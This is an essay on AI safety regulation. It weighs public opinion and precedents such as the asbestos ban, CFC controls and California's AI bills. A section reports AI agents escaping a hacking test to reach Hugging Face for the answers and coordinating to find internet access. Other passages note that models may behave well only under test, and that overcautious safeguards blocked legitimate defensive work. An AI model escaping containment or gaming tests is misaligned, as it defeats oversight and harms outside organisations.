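Most Americans already believe that AI is dangerous. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and that 86% would require developers to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed AI down. 30% said American AI companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47% said the companies should slow down.

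An AP-NORC poll in October had similar results. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64% of respondents thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same of competing with China.

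This concern predates the summer's news about AI agents escaping from their tests. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% held that view. Pew offered a "not sure" option, so its figure isn't strictly comparable with AP-NORC's. Quinnipiac asked the same question in March and September, whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and the answers changed little. The escapes seem to have confirmed people's views more than they changed them.

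Some pollsters have asked directly about the trade-off between AI safety and competitiveness. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* (December 2025) reported that eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred speed to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that a majority would choose stricter rules even at the risk of losing America's lead.

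People don't always see a trade-off between safety and competitiveness. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans want to slow AI down and also think the country must develop it faster than China does. Voters who hold both views may support a safety rule until someone shows them how it would make the country less competitive.

They may also underestimate what there is to lose. Americans who say China is ahead in AI outnumber those who say the United States is by three to one, although many aren't sure, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). People who think the United States has already lost its lead will readily say in a survey that they would give it up.

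President Trump has taken the opposite view from most of the public. The Conversation's *Trump backs unregulated AI to beat China* (2026) reports that on 21 September he posted "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and named China as the main threat. The next day he told the United Nations that the people who had predicted disaster from global warming were now predicting it from AI. He also rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control the technology. In terms of the accounting rule, he was arguing that p is small and C is large.

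A United Nations scientific panel had just published a brief on the escape of OpenAI's agents, warning of a slight but real potential for catastrophic and irreversible harm, as Seth Borenstein reported in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (2026). The finding, the expert assessment and the public alarm therefore all came within about two months of the incident, whereas in the ozone case twelve years passed between the first paper and the NASA assessment. But the president didn't share the belief that the danger was serious.

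The Senate and the agencies, rather than Reagan's White House, carried the ozone policy forward at first. Voters worried about AI have given today's politicians less reason to push for AI policy. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten trusted neither party on AI, which leaves a party little to gain from the issue. Three-quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, but only about half of Republicans did.

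### After the agents escaped

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents taking part in a test of hacking ability turned an internal software registry into a message board, coordinated with one another and searched for ways onto the internet. They had correctly inferred that Hugging Face held the answers to the test. By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them.

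The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records, which showed that its models had hacked three companies since April without anyone noticing. The cause was different. According to BTPM's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?* (2026), a misunderstanding with an outside contractor had left the test environment connected to the internet, and the models showed no sign of trying to cheat. One model attacked a real company that had the same name as the test's fictional target. Google and Meta later acknowledged incidents that they also traced to faulty test set-ups. On the same day in August, the British government's AI safety laboratory and OpenAI revealed further escapes, as Ana Maria Constantin reported in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (2026).

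People could draw different lessons from these events. Agents that work around their restrictions are evidence that developers can't yet control what they build, while a wrongly connected network is evidence of carelessness, which ordinary rules could address. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher, Manson and Robertson (*Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, 2026) that a mainstream security company that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits and possibly regulators.

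The White House responded with the Accord on Super Intelligence, which carries no penalties and doesn't require companies to publish their audits, according to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached* (2026). Zachary Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

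Leaders of over 20 countries called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, but neither the United States nor China signed, as Gulf News reported in *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address* (2026). The two were, however, discussing a channel for raising concerns about AI with each other. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks. The cost of that order falls on the banks, as possible victims. It protects people at home without slowing any AI developer, so a regulator can issue it without waiting for rivals.

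Research on earlier disasters suggests that responses will be uneven. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland compared American policymaking after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Sudden disasters drew attention to a problem, but that attention led to policy more readily where organised experts already had proposals. Seismologists and engineers had them after earthquakes, but there was no comparable group for hurricanes. The Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended a deadlock of more than a decade over who should pay for spills, and Congress passed a law the following year.

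The ozone hole fits this pattern. When it appeared, Haas's network already had a theory that could explain it and was pressing for international controls. AI also has many experts with proposals, but the incidents did limited visible damage. The models stole data and credentials, and nobody is known to have died. Officials could treat that as a warning or as a technical fault that the companies had since fixed.

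Some took it as a reason to worry about China. Daniel Remler, a former State Department official, told Gallagher and colleagues that Chinese models would soon be able to hack American organisations autonomously, and that the United States should expand its AI-powered defences now. A person can believe firmly in the danger and still oppose slowing American developers. If the harm is most likely to come from a rival's system, a domestic rule prevents little of it, and falling behind could make it worse.

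The same administration had already imposed a costly safety measure when it found a danger convincing. In June 2026, before the escapes became public, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns. It let the model return two weeks later with a new safeguard that also blocked some harmless requests. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's leading models in its defence. Their safeguards blocked the requests because they did not distinguish analysing an attack from launching one, so Hugging Face used a Chinese model instead.

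## Confidence that the remedy will work

A government can take a danger seriously and still refuse a safety rule because it expects the rule to do little good or to cause harm itself. Anthropic's safeguards, for example, caused harm when they hampered Hugging Face's defence.

Officials who doubt a remedy usually question whether it reduces the danger when people follow it, whether anyone can measure compliance, or whether it creates new risks.

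All three affect e, the share of the expected harm that the remedy removes. The earlier hypothetical danger has an expected loss of $20 billion a year. Suppose a rule that costs $6 billion a year would halve the danger if every company obeyed, a benefit of $10 billion a year. If inspectors can't tell who is complying and only 60% of companies do, the rule removes about 30% of the danger. If the replacement technology then causes harm equal to 10% of the original danger, the net reduction is 20%, or $4 billion a year, which is less than the rule costs even though the estimate of the original danger hasn't changed.

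### The American ban on asbestos

Asbestos resists fire, and manufacturers put it in brakes, pipes, roofing and insulation. Workers who inhale the dust can develop lung cancer and other fatal diseases. The American attempt to ban it is a useful case because foreign competition mattered little and the dispute was mostly about the remedy. The ban covered imports, so American manufacturers wouldn't have lost their home market to foreign asbestos products.

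The EPA began work on an asbestos rule in 1979, according to *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit ruling that struck most of it down. The agency reviewed more than a hundred studies and concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. In 1989 it banned most products containing asbestos, in three stages ending in 1996. It expected the ban to save 148 to 202 lives by 2000, depending on whether it discounted future lives, at a cost of $450–800 million.

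That works out at roughly $2–5 million per life, but the judges didn't stop at the average. They went through the agency's figures product by product:

| Product | Lives saved by 2000 | Cost ($ million) | Cost per life ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |
| Paper products | 0.6 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |

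Most of the benefit came from brakes, which were comparatively cheap to replace. Pipe, shingles and coatings accounted for well over a third of the total cost but less than 5% of the lives saved. The estimate for gaskets depended on a new way of calculating workers' exposure, which the EPA adopted after its hearings had closed, so manufacturers never had a chance to challenge it. The change raised the expected number of lives saved from about 7 to 32.

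The Toxic Substances Control Act, the law behind the ban, allowed the EPA to use only the "least burdensome" requirement that would protect people adequately. It listed the options, from a total ban down to warning labels and record-keeping. The judges held that the agency could impose a ban only after showing that the milder options would not protect people adequately. But the EPA had compared just two situations, one with no further rules and one with no asbestos. It had considered five versions of the ban, which differed only in their dates.

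This mattered because manufacturers argued that stricter workplace controls could cut exposure to asbestos from brakes by as much as 90%. If they were right, a ban should be credited only with eliminating the remaining 10%. The relevant e is the extra harm a strict rule prevents compared with the next-best rule, and the EPA hadn't estimated it.

The agency argued that contractors seldom followed workplace safety rules. An inspector can check for a banned product at the factory or the port, whereas a limit on fibres in the air has to be met in every garage that repairs brakes. The judges replied that an agency must assume the government will make reasonable efforts to enforce its own rules. That principle is sensible for a court, since otherwise any agency could justify a ban by pointing to poor enforcement, but it meant that the comparison left out a real difference in how easily the two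 remedies could be enforced.

### Brakes, pipes and new dangers

The EPA's worst difficulty was with the products that would replace asbestos. Brakes accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths it expected to prevent. Most new vehicles already had asbestos-free brakes, and the judges thought a ban for those vehicles looked reasonable. But older cars had brakes designed around asbestos. Engineers the EPA had hired to study the matter couldn't say whether the replacements would be safe in those cars, and one testified that deaths from skidding would probably outnumber the cancers prevented. The EPA hadn't investigated that risk and was relying on another agency to regulate the new brakes later.

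The likely replacements for asbestos pipe were ductile iron and PVC, a plastic made from a chemical that causes cancer. The EPA conceded that making either might cause about as much cancer as making asbestos pipe. It argued that it shouldn't have to measure the risk of every replacement before acting on a serious, well-known danger. The judges answered that "a death is a death", whichever product causes it. They expected the agency to respond when somebody produced credible evidence that a substitute was dangerous, though they didn't ask it to test every substitute.

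Some of the court's comparisons were unfair to the EPA. It compared the fraction of a life that the pipe ban would save each year with as many as twenty deaths a year from PVC plants. But that estimate covered PVC plants in general, and the ban would have caused only some of their production. The costs per life saved also left out everyone saved after 2000, although a young worker exposed to asbestos might not fall ill for decades. The judges criticised the EPA for this omission but still used the resulting costs against it.

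The objection about brakes is much harder to dismiss. The EPA was asking millions of drivers to change a part that prevents crashes, and it didn't know whether the change would save lives overall.

### Asbestos after 1991

The judges sent the rule back to the EPA, which could have tried again with a narrower ban, and new-car brakes were an obvious candidate. But the agency gave up on using its power to ban chemicals, and Rothschild (2024), a legal scholar, writes that people long considered the Toxic Substances Control Act a dead letter. As a result of the asbestos defeat, other chemicals also escaped regulation, including some for which the evidence about remedies may have been much better.

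Little of the 1989 rule survived. The EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out* lists flooring felt, rollboard, some kinds of paper and any new use of asbestos as still banned. Several older bans that the EPA and a consumer safety agency had issued under other laws also remained. These include bans on wall-patching compounds and some sprayed coatings, according to the EPA's *U.S. Federal Bans on Asbestos*.

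Congress removed the "least burdensome" wording from the law in 2016. In 2024, 35 years after the first ban, the EPA banned chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. It gave some chlorine producers up to 12 years to convert their plants.

### California's two AI bills

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed one AI safety bill in September 2024 and signed another exactly a year later. The first, SB 1047, would have applied to developers of the largest AI models. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), they would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general and have a way to turn their models off. The attorney general could have held them liable if their models caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

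In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) accepted that the danger was real, writing that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", but he objected to the remedy. The bill selected models by how much money and computing power it took to build them, and he thought smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. A law that ignored those could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill would apply strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not the use was risky. He wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of what AI systems can do and where they are heading.

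Newsom also raised competitiveness, pointing out that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and warning against curtailing innovation. The state's chamber of commerce, CalChamber, thanked him for the veto and said the bill would have put California's place as the global hub of innovation at "tremendous risk".

The second bill, SB 53, requires less. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they apply national and international standards and the industry's best practices, according to the California Governor's Office in *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). Companies and members of the public can report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency services office. The law protects whistleblowers, allows the attorney general to seek civil penalties, and requires a state department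 to recommend updates every year. Developers must also both write and follow protocols for managing catastrophic risk, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins in *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025).

Newsom (2025) said in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* that a report he had commissioned from AI experts after the veto gave the state a roadmap for regulating "prudently and proactively". He noted that Congress had set no national standards and that SB 53 allowed for them if Congress later set them.

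Newsom's main objection to SB 1047 also applies to SB 53, which puts its heaviest duties on large developers, so a small but dangerous model could escape them. His signing message offered no evidence that any particular safeguard works. The biggest change was in what the state asked of companies. They can publish a framework and report incidents without knowing how to make a model safe, and officials can easily check whether they have done so. If the frameworks prove useless, the state will have wasted some of the companies' time, but it will have a record of what they tried and what went wrong.

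It is hard to say how much of Newsom's change of mind was due to the experts and how much to the weaker bill. The same features that make SB 53 a less risky remedy would also make it easier for companies to accept, so both explanations predict the same decision.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk duties

The European Union's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems, separate from its rules for developers of general-purpose models. Some high-risk systems are stand-alone programs, such as software that screens job applicants, while others are parts of products such as lifts and medical devices. The duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems and a year later for those built into products. Shortly before the first date, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

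The legislators explained that technical standards and official guidance were late, and that member states were behind in setting up enforcement authorities. Starting on time would have risked a large increase in costs. Standards matter because the Act's requirements are general. It requires a system to be accurate and robust, for example, but doesn't specify which tests the system has to pass. Danish Standards, in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, describes the standards as a way to turn the legal requirements into concrete processes. A company that follows an official European standard is also legally presumed to comply. Without standards, companies would have had to guess what the law required, and inspectors would have had little to check them against.

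When the member states' governments approved the change on 29 June 2026, Cyprus's deputy minister for European affairs called it a step towards "a more competitive European Union", according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*. The Council traced the effort to reports by former Italian prime ministers Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta, which had prompted EU leaders to call for lighter regulation.

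The European Commission originally proposed linking the start of the duties to the availability of standards or other support, as a government would if missing standards were its only concern. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around a fixed date, but if the standards are late again, the EU will have to choose between enforcing duties when nobody can measure compliance and postponing them a second time.

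The wish to reduce burdens on business better explains the rest of the package, which extended simplified treatment to more medium-sized companies, loosened a duty to train staff in AI, and removed machinery from the Act's direct scope. Late standards can't explain these changes, because they will last after the standards arrive. That wish probably also made the delay easier to pass. Agence Europe, in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*, reported a vote of 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions.

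The delay will also have effects after 2027. A company that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system before the duties start can generally keep selling that model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change. The postponement gives companies sixteen more months to get stand-alone systems onto the market under this exemption. This reduces the protection of people affected by those products, although the legislators said they weren't reducing the level of protection.

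In the same regulation, the EU banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent or child sexual abuse material, with effect from December 2026. Providers whose systems could foreseeably produce such images must have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, a phrase as general as anything in the postponed duties. But an inspector can ask a system for a forbidden image and see whether it produces one. Establishing that hiring software is sufficiently accurate or free of bias is much harder.

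### Evidence that AI safeguards work

Regulators of frontier AI have little evidence on whether existing safeguards work outside the laboratory. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that evidence on the real-world effectiveness of AI risk management "remains limited". Too few developers report incidents or monitor what happens after release for anyone to tell how well current practices reduce risk or how consistently companies follow them. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but the frameworks differ in the risks they cover and in what the companies promise to do when a model becomes more dangerous. Outsiders have no established way to validate a developer's decision before a release that the remaining risk is acceptable.

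The technical evidence is somewhat better. Attackers now find it harder to make a model produce harmful output, although they can sometimes still succeed by rewording a request or splitting it into small steps. Bengio and colleagues describe how developers can make a system more robust by layering several safeguards, though they recommend no policies. The benefit depends on whether the safeguards fail independently. Three safeguards that each stop 90% of attacks would let through one attack in a thousand if they fail independently, but one in ten if the same attacks defeat all three.

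Developers test safeguards by "red-teaming", in which people or automated systems act as attackers. A successful attack proves that a safeguard has a weakness, but a failed one is much weaker evidence that it has none. Results can depend on who is on the team, how many attempts they make and which tools the model can use, and some researchers doubt that other teams could reproduce them. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so a model may behave well only during tests.

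The remedy is weaker still for open-weight models, because users can remove the safeguards more easily and the developer can't recall a model that anyone can copy. A rule that works for a model running on the developer's own computers may do almost nothing for an open-weight one. Checking what a foreign developer has done is also a problem, because it depends on cooperation from that developer's government.

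Bengio and colleagues drew on evidence published before December 2025. The escapes disclosed in the summer of 2026 are further evidence against one safeguard, the isolated environments in which developers test their models. A government that requires more testing of dangerous abilities also has to require secure places to do it, or the tests will create some of the danger they are supposed to detect.

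### Acting before there is proof

A regulator that waits for proof accepts the danger in the meantime. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that governments that demand too much evidence before acting will systematically neglect some risks. They point out that people used calls for evidence to delay action on tobacco around 1965 and on fossil fuels around 1985, and to protect both industries.

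Those precedents justify suspicion, but they don't show whether a particular demand for evidence is a stalling tactic. The asbestos manufacturers had good reason to want a delay, but they were right that nobody had shown the replacement brakes to be safe. A more useful test is whether the people asking for evidence can name a study that would satisfy them.

Casper and colleagues answer that governments should begin with rules that produce evidence. Simple arithmetic supports this. Suppose a regulator faces the same $20 billion danger and thinks a $6 billion rule is equally likely to remove half of it or none. The rule's expected benefit is $5 billion a year, which is less than its cost, so the regulator should refuse it. But if a trial could establish which is true, it would have an even chance of leading to a rule that gains $4 billion a year after costs. The trial is therefore worth $2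 billion for every year the rule would later apply, less any harm that occurs while the regulator waits for the result.

Casper and colleagues propose 15 evidence-seeking goals and find that Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, South Korea, Britain and the United States could all do more to meet them. Bengio and colleagues report that a year later China, the EU and the United States had begun to introduce measures such as safety evaluations, disclosure rules and incident reporting. SB 53 is a rule of this kind.

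Evidence of a danger can exist before anyone has died. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom had requested from experts, counts historical comparisons, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as evidence alongside observed harm. These other kinds of evidence matter most for a disaster that has never happened, because there are no past cases to count. Near misses, such as an agent that escapes and does little damage, are then some of the best data available, provided companies have to report them.

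A regulator could learn a good deal about a particular AI safeguard from a fairly simple experiment. Outside testers would attack the same model with and without the safeguard, using the same time and tools, and record how often they succeeded. They would also count the legitimate requests it blocked, including those from people defending against an attack. Repeating the experiment with a milder safeguard would provide the comparison that the EPA never made for asbestos. The results would give the regulator an estimate of e and some idea of the side effects, though they would not prove that the safeguard prevents catastrophes.

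The regulator could also act first where the evidence is strongest. The judges in the asbestos case were willing to let unquantifiable benefits tip a close decision, and they nearly approved the ban on asbestos brakes in new vehicles. The EPA tied its best-supported measure to its worst by treating new cars, old cars, water pipes and roof shingles as one problem. An AI regulator could instead require strong safeguards against a few clearly dangerous uses while it studied the rest. It could announce in advance which test results would make it extend the rule, so companies couldn't respond to each new finding by asking for another study.

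## A substitute that is ready in time

A ban on asbestos brakes in new vehicles would have cost American carmakers little, because they were already fitting a substitute to most new vehicles. Governments face a harder decision when nobody has a substitute yet, and lawmakers have made different choices.

### Substitutes in the law

Section 6 of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires the EPA, before it bans a use of a chemical, to consider "to the extent practicable" whether feasible and safer alternatives "will be reasonably available as a substitute" when the ban takes effect. The lack of a substitute doesn't by itself prevent a ban.

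The relevant date is the day the ban takes effect, which the EPA chooses. A ban has to begin within five years of the final rule, but Congress set no fixed limit for completing it. An alternative that is three years from the market can therefore count if the agency gives companies at least three years. The agency can temporarily exempt a critical use that has no feasible safer alternative. It can also exempt a use when compliance would significantly disrupt the economy, national security or critical infrastructure. It must exempt replacement parts for complex products designed before the rule, such as brakes for older cars, unless those parts contribute significantly to the risk.

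In its 2024 asbestos ban, the EPA based its deadlines on the substitutes for asbestos. It immediately stopped asbestos imports for the eight chlorine plants that still relied on it. According to AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists, the agency expected five of them to switch to asbestos-free versions of the same equipment within five years. The other three had longer deadlines because they were adopting a different technology. Industry groups, unions and health groups all challenged the rule. Judge Engelhardt (2026), in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, dismissed all the challenges in November because none of the parties had shown standing to sue.

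The European Union puts the burden of proof on the company that wants to keep using a dangerous chemical. Under REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, companies need an authorisation to use certain substances after a cut-off date. If a company can't show that it controls the risk adequately, reachonline.eu's *Article 60* allows authorisation only when the benefits to society outweigh the risk and there are "no suitable alternative substances or technologies".

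According to the European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020), an alternative is suitable only if companies can use it in the EU by the cut-off date. One that is still in research doesn't count, even at an advanced stage. But if it remains uncertain whether a suitable alternative exists, the applicant loses, because a European court ruled in 2019 that the applicant must prove there is none.

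When a substitute works for other companies but isn't feasible for the applicant, the applicant can still get an authorisation if it submits a plan and timetable for switching. When no company has a substitute, the Commission doesn't require a plan, but it still reviews the authorisation periodically. The law therefore puts more pressure on companies whose competitors have already found a substitute than on an industry where nobody has.

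In *How to find and analyse alternatives in the authorisation process*, the campaign groups ChemSec and ClientEarth complain that the Commission has been too lenient, granting some authorisations even when alternatives were available. They say this rewarded the slowest firms and hurt those selling safer products. The procedure is unlikely to change soon. In April 2026 the Commission dropped its plans for a full revision of REACH, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026).

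Congress was much tougher on PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals once common in electrical equipment. In 1976 it banned their manufacture from the start of 1979, whether or not a substitute was ready. The EPA could grant exemptions of up to a year, but only if the use posed no unreasonable risk and there had been "good faith efforts" to develop a safer replacement.

### Spray cans and refrigerators

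When the EPA banned most CFC aerosols in the United States in 1978, shoppers could already buy pump sprays and roll-on deodorants. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) describes the early aerosol measures as essentially free because they required no significant research. The ban, which exempted medical inhalers, covered about half of American CFC use (Gareau, 2010, *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*), and this half was the cheapest to give up.

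CFCs were harder to replace in refrigerators and air conditioners, which need a fluid that vaporises at a low temperature and preferably doesn't burn, corrode metal or poison people. In 1980 the EPA proposed a freeze on the remaining uses of CFCs, but industry blocked it. Some manufacturers had started looking for replacements in the late 1970s but gave up around 1981. They expected the new chemicals to cost two to five times as much as CFCs, and without regulation few customers would have paid that.

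The aerosol ban did not change this. There were still few patents and scientific articles about the likely replacements until 1987, and American companies used more CFCs in products the ban didn't cover. Banning only the uses that are easy to replace can reduce the danger quickly, but it gives firms little reason to develop substitutes for the rest.

Chemists already knew what kinds of compounds might replace CFCs. CFC-12, a common coolant, has two ozone-destroying chlorine atoms in each molecule. Replacing one with hydrogen produces HCFC-22, and replacing both produces HFC-32, which has no chlorine. Chemists had been patenting compounds of these types since the 1930s. But companies still had to learn how to make most of them cheaply in bulk, whether they were toxic, and how to redesign equipment built for CFCs.

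### Research after the Montreal Protocol

Dugoua studied whether the Montreal Protocol of 1987 prompted research on CFC substitutes or whether earlier research made the treaty possible. She identified 14 molecules that experts had considered the best candidates to replace CFCs, 12 from a scientific report of December 1988 and two from later histories. She then searched American patents and 1.8 million scientific articles for every known name of each molecule.

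Chemical research was growing anyway, so she compared the substitutes with industrial chemicals that American law classes as hazardous air pollutants, which have similar uses but no connection with ozone. She chose the 28 whose numbers of patents or articles had followed the trend most similar to the substitutes' before the treaty. She also treated the 14 substitutes as a single group and compared them with a weighted blend of other chemicals whose combined record had matched the group's up to 1985.

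| Method | Extra patents a year, 1988–1992 | Increase | Extra articles a year, 1988–1995 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 comparison chemicals | 21 per substitute | almost 400% | 13 per substitute | 576% |
| Weighted blend | 84 for the whole group | 135% | 49 for the whole group | 177% |

Dugoua rounds these results to 400% and 500% for the first method and 135% and 180% for the second. The second method is probably the better guide to the total amount of new work, because about four in ten of the patents mention more than one substitute and the first method counts each of those several times, while the second counts it once. Even an increase of 135% means that patenting more than doubled.

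Dugoua looked at patent filings for substitutes month by month and found no rush when governments signed the treaty. Filings increased gradually, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. If companies had finished the research earlier and kept it secret until the treaty created a market, they would have filed as soon as governments signed, before a competitor could. DuPont and Allied, the two most active companies, filed some influential patents within weeks of the signing, so they probably had a head start on a few technologies, but most of their patents came after 1989. Of the 566 firms that patented substitutes after the treaty, 87% had never done so before.

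She also considered whether consumer pressure explained the increase. Six of the molecules had only industrial uses that shoppers would never see, such as cleaning precision parts, and patents for almost all six rose sharply too.

These results are good evidence that most of the work came after 1987, but weaker evidence that the treaty alone caused it. The estimates include the effects of the stricter agreements of 1990 and 1992 and of the national laws that followed. In March 1988 scientists also attributed the Antarctic ozone hole to CFCs, which must have made executives expect tougher rules whatever the treaty required. Patents also measure effort rather than success, since a company can patent a coolant that never becomes a usable product.

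### Whether the substitutes were ready

The study contradicts a common account of the treaty's success. Sunstein wrote that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives, and The New York Times stated in 2002 that substitutes had been readily available. However, DeSombre (2000) writes in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* that American companies had done some research, but no replacement was readily apparent and any replacement was likely to be expensive. Gareau agrees that substitutes weren't readily available, but he argues that the chemical industry accepted the treaty only once it was fairly clear that profitable ones were on the way.

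Much of the disagreement is about what "ready" means. In 1987 companies could cut their use of CFCs substantially by recycling them and using them more efficiently. They also had promising replacements for particular products, and in 1988 American regulators approved HCFC-22 for fast-food packaging. For most refrigeration, they had only a shortlist of possible substitutes that needed years of work. The early cuts would be cheap, but nobody could predict how much more the later ones would cost.

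Governments could therefore act before a substitute was finished, but they needed enough cheap cuts to start with and good reason to expect that firms could find the rest at a tolerable cost. If chemists had known of no promising molecules, the same treaty would have been much riskier.

### From a 50% cut to a full phase-out

The negotiators in Montreal could not agree on a complete ban and settled for a 50% cut, which reflected what industry thought it could achieve by the late 1990s. In 1990 and 1992 governments tightened the agreement, eventually requiring developed countries to phase out the main CFCs completely by 1996.

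Dugoua argues that the modest first target made the later one affordable. Suppose each half of a country's CFC use does $5 billion of damage a year. Eliminating the first half would cost $1 billion a year, but eliminating the second would cost $8 billion with existing technology, so the government accepts only the first cut. While companies work on that cut and prepare for stricter rules that may follow, they find ways to reduce the cost of the second to $3 billion. The government then accepts the second cut too, although its view of the danger hasn't changed.

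Economists' standard models of environmental treaties leave out the possibility that early cuts make later ones cheaper. In Scott Barrett's 1994 model, each country pays for its own cuts while every country shares the benefits. A treaty attracts many countries only if cuts are cheap, and then they would have made most of the cuts without it. Barrett treated the cost of cuts as fixed. Dugoua suggests making the cost of each new cut depend on how much countries have already cut, so a weak treaty can lead to a strong one. But she measured research rather than the cost of eliminating CFCs, so her results don't show how much of the treaty's later tightening came from cheaper substitutes and how much from stronger evidence of danger.

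The treaty also made it unusually easy for governments to raise their targets. DeSombre explains that a two-thirds majority could speed up the phase-out of a chemical the treaty already covered. The change bound every member six months after formal notification, even those that hadn't voted for it. Adding a new chemical still required each country to ratify an amendment. If a substitute arrived early, governments could quickly bring the phase-out forward without renegotiating the treaty, and companies had to allow for that possibility.

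The Montreal Protocol's first target, a 50% cut in CFCs, was weak but binding. The treaty restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join and threatened to ban imports of their products made with CFCs. Without such penalties, companies might have assumed that governments would abandon the cut as soon as it became expensive, and decided not to fund research into substitutes.

### Methyl bromide

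The same treaty worked much more slowly on methyl bromide, a pesticide that American farmers used mainly to grow strawberries and tomatoes. Governments added it to the treaty in 1992 and later set 2005 as the date for developed countries to stop using it. But the United States threatened in 2003 to leave the treaty, and then obtained exemptions. Gareau wrote in 2010 that farmers were still using the pesticide.

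He attributes the difference largely to money. The biggest CFC producers could expect to profit from selling the replacements, whereas methyl bromide's producers opposed a ban and American growers feared losing market share. The treaty's experts had helped make CFC substitutes practical, but they disagreed about whether the alternatives to methyl bromide worked, and some had links to the industry.

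The exemptions for the two chemicals also differed. A country could keep using a CFC only for an "essential" purpose, meaning one necessary for the general functioning of society. In 1992 governments set up a process for judging such requests, and they rejected a number of them. For methyl bromide they created a "critical use" exemption, which gave much more weight to market conditions for the individual user. A substitute that works for most strawberry growers may still be too expensive for some, so if each grower can apply on that basis, someone will nearly always qualify. Regulators applying REACH also consider whether an alternative is feasible for the particular applicant, which creates a similar opening, though the company then has to plan its switch.

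A generous exemption can also delay the substitute. A farmer who expects to keep using methyl bromide has little reason to pay for an alternative, and a company that might develop one can't count on having customers.

This comparison covers only two chemicals, which differed in several ways at once. The public cared far more about CFCs, for example, and the scientific evidence against them was clearer. So the comparison can't establish which difference mattered most. It does show that a deadline in a binding treaty isn't always enough to produce a substitute that users will accept.

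### Clean cars by 1975

Some governments have set standards that no available technology could meet, to make an industry develop technology that could. These are called technology-forcing rules. The best-known example is the US Clean Air Act of 1970. Congress required 1975 cars to emit 90% less carbon monoxide and unburned fuel than 1970 models, and 1976 cars to emit 90% less nitrogen oxide than 1971 models. It based these targets on what public health seemed to require, and no carmaker knew how to meet them in mass-produced cars.

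The Act allowed the EPA to postpone the standards by one year. To get a delay, a company had to show that it had tried in good faith, that the technology wasn't available, and that the delay was essential to the public interest or health and welfare. The EPA's head, William Ruckelshaus, refused the carmakers' request in 1972, and they sued.

In *International Harvester v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), a federal appeals court told the EPA to reconsider. No car had yet met the 1975 limits after driving 50,000 miles, the distance the controls had to last. The EPA had adjusted the results of shorter tests to predict that cars would pass, and the judges weren't convinced that the adjustments were reliable.

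The judges compared the harm that two possible mistakes could do. If the EPA granted a delay that the industry didn't need, the air would be somewhat dirtier for a while. If it refused one that the industry did need, companies might be unable to sell their cars, with serious consequences for jobs and the economy. The judges thought the second mistake would be much worse, so they required the agency to have strong evidence before it could refuse.

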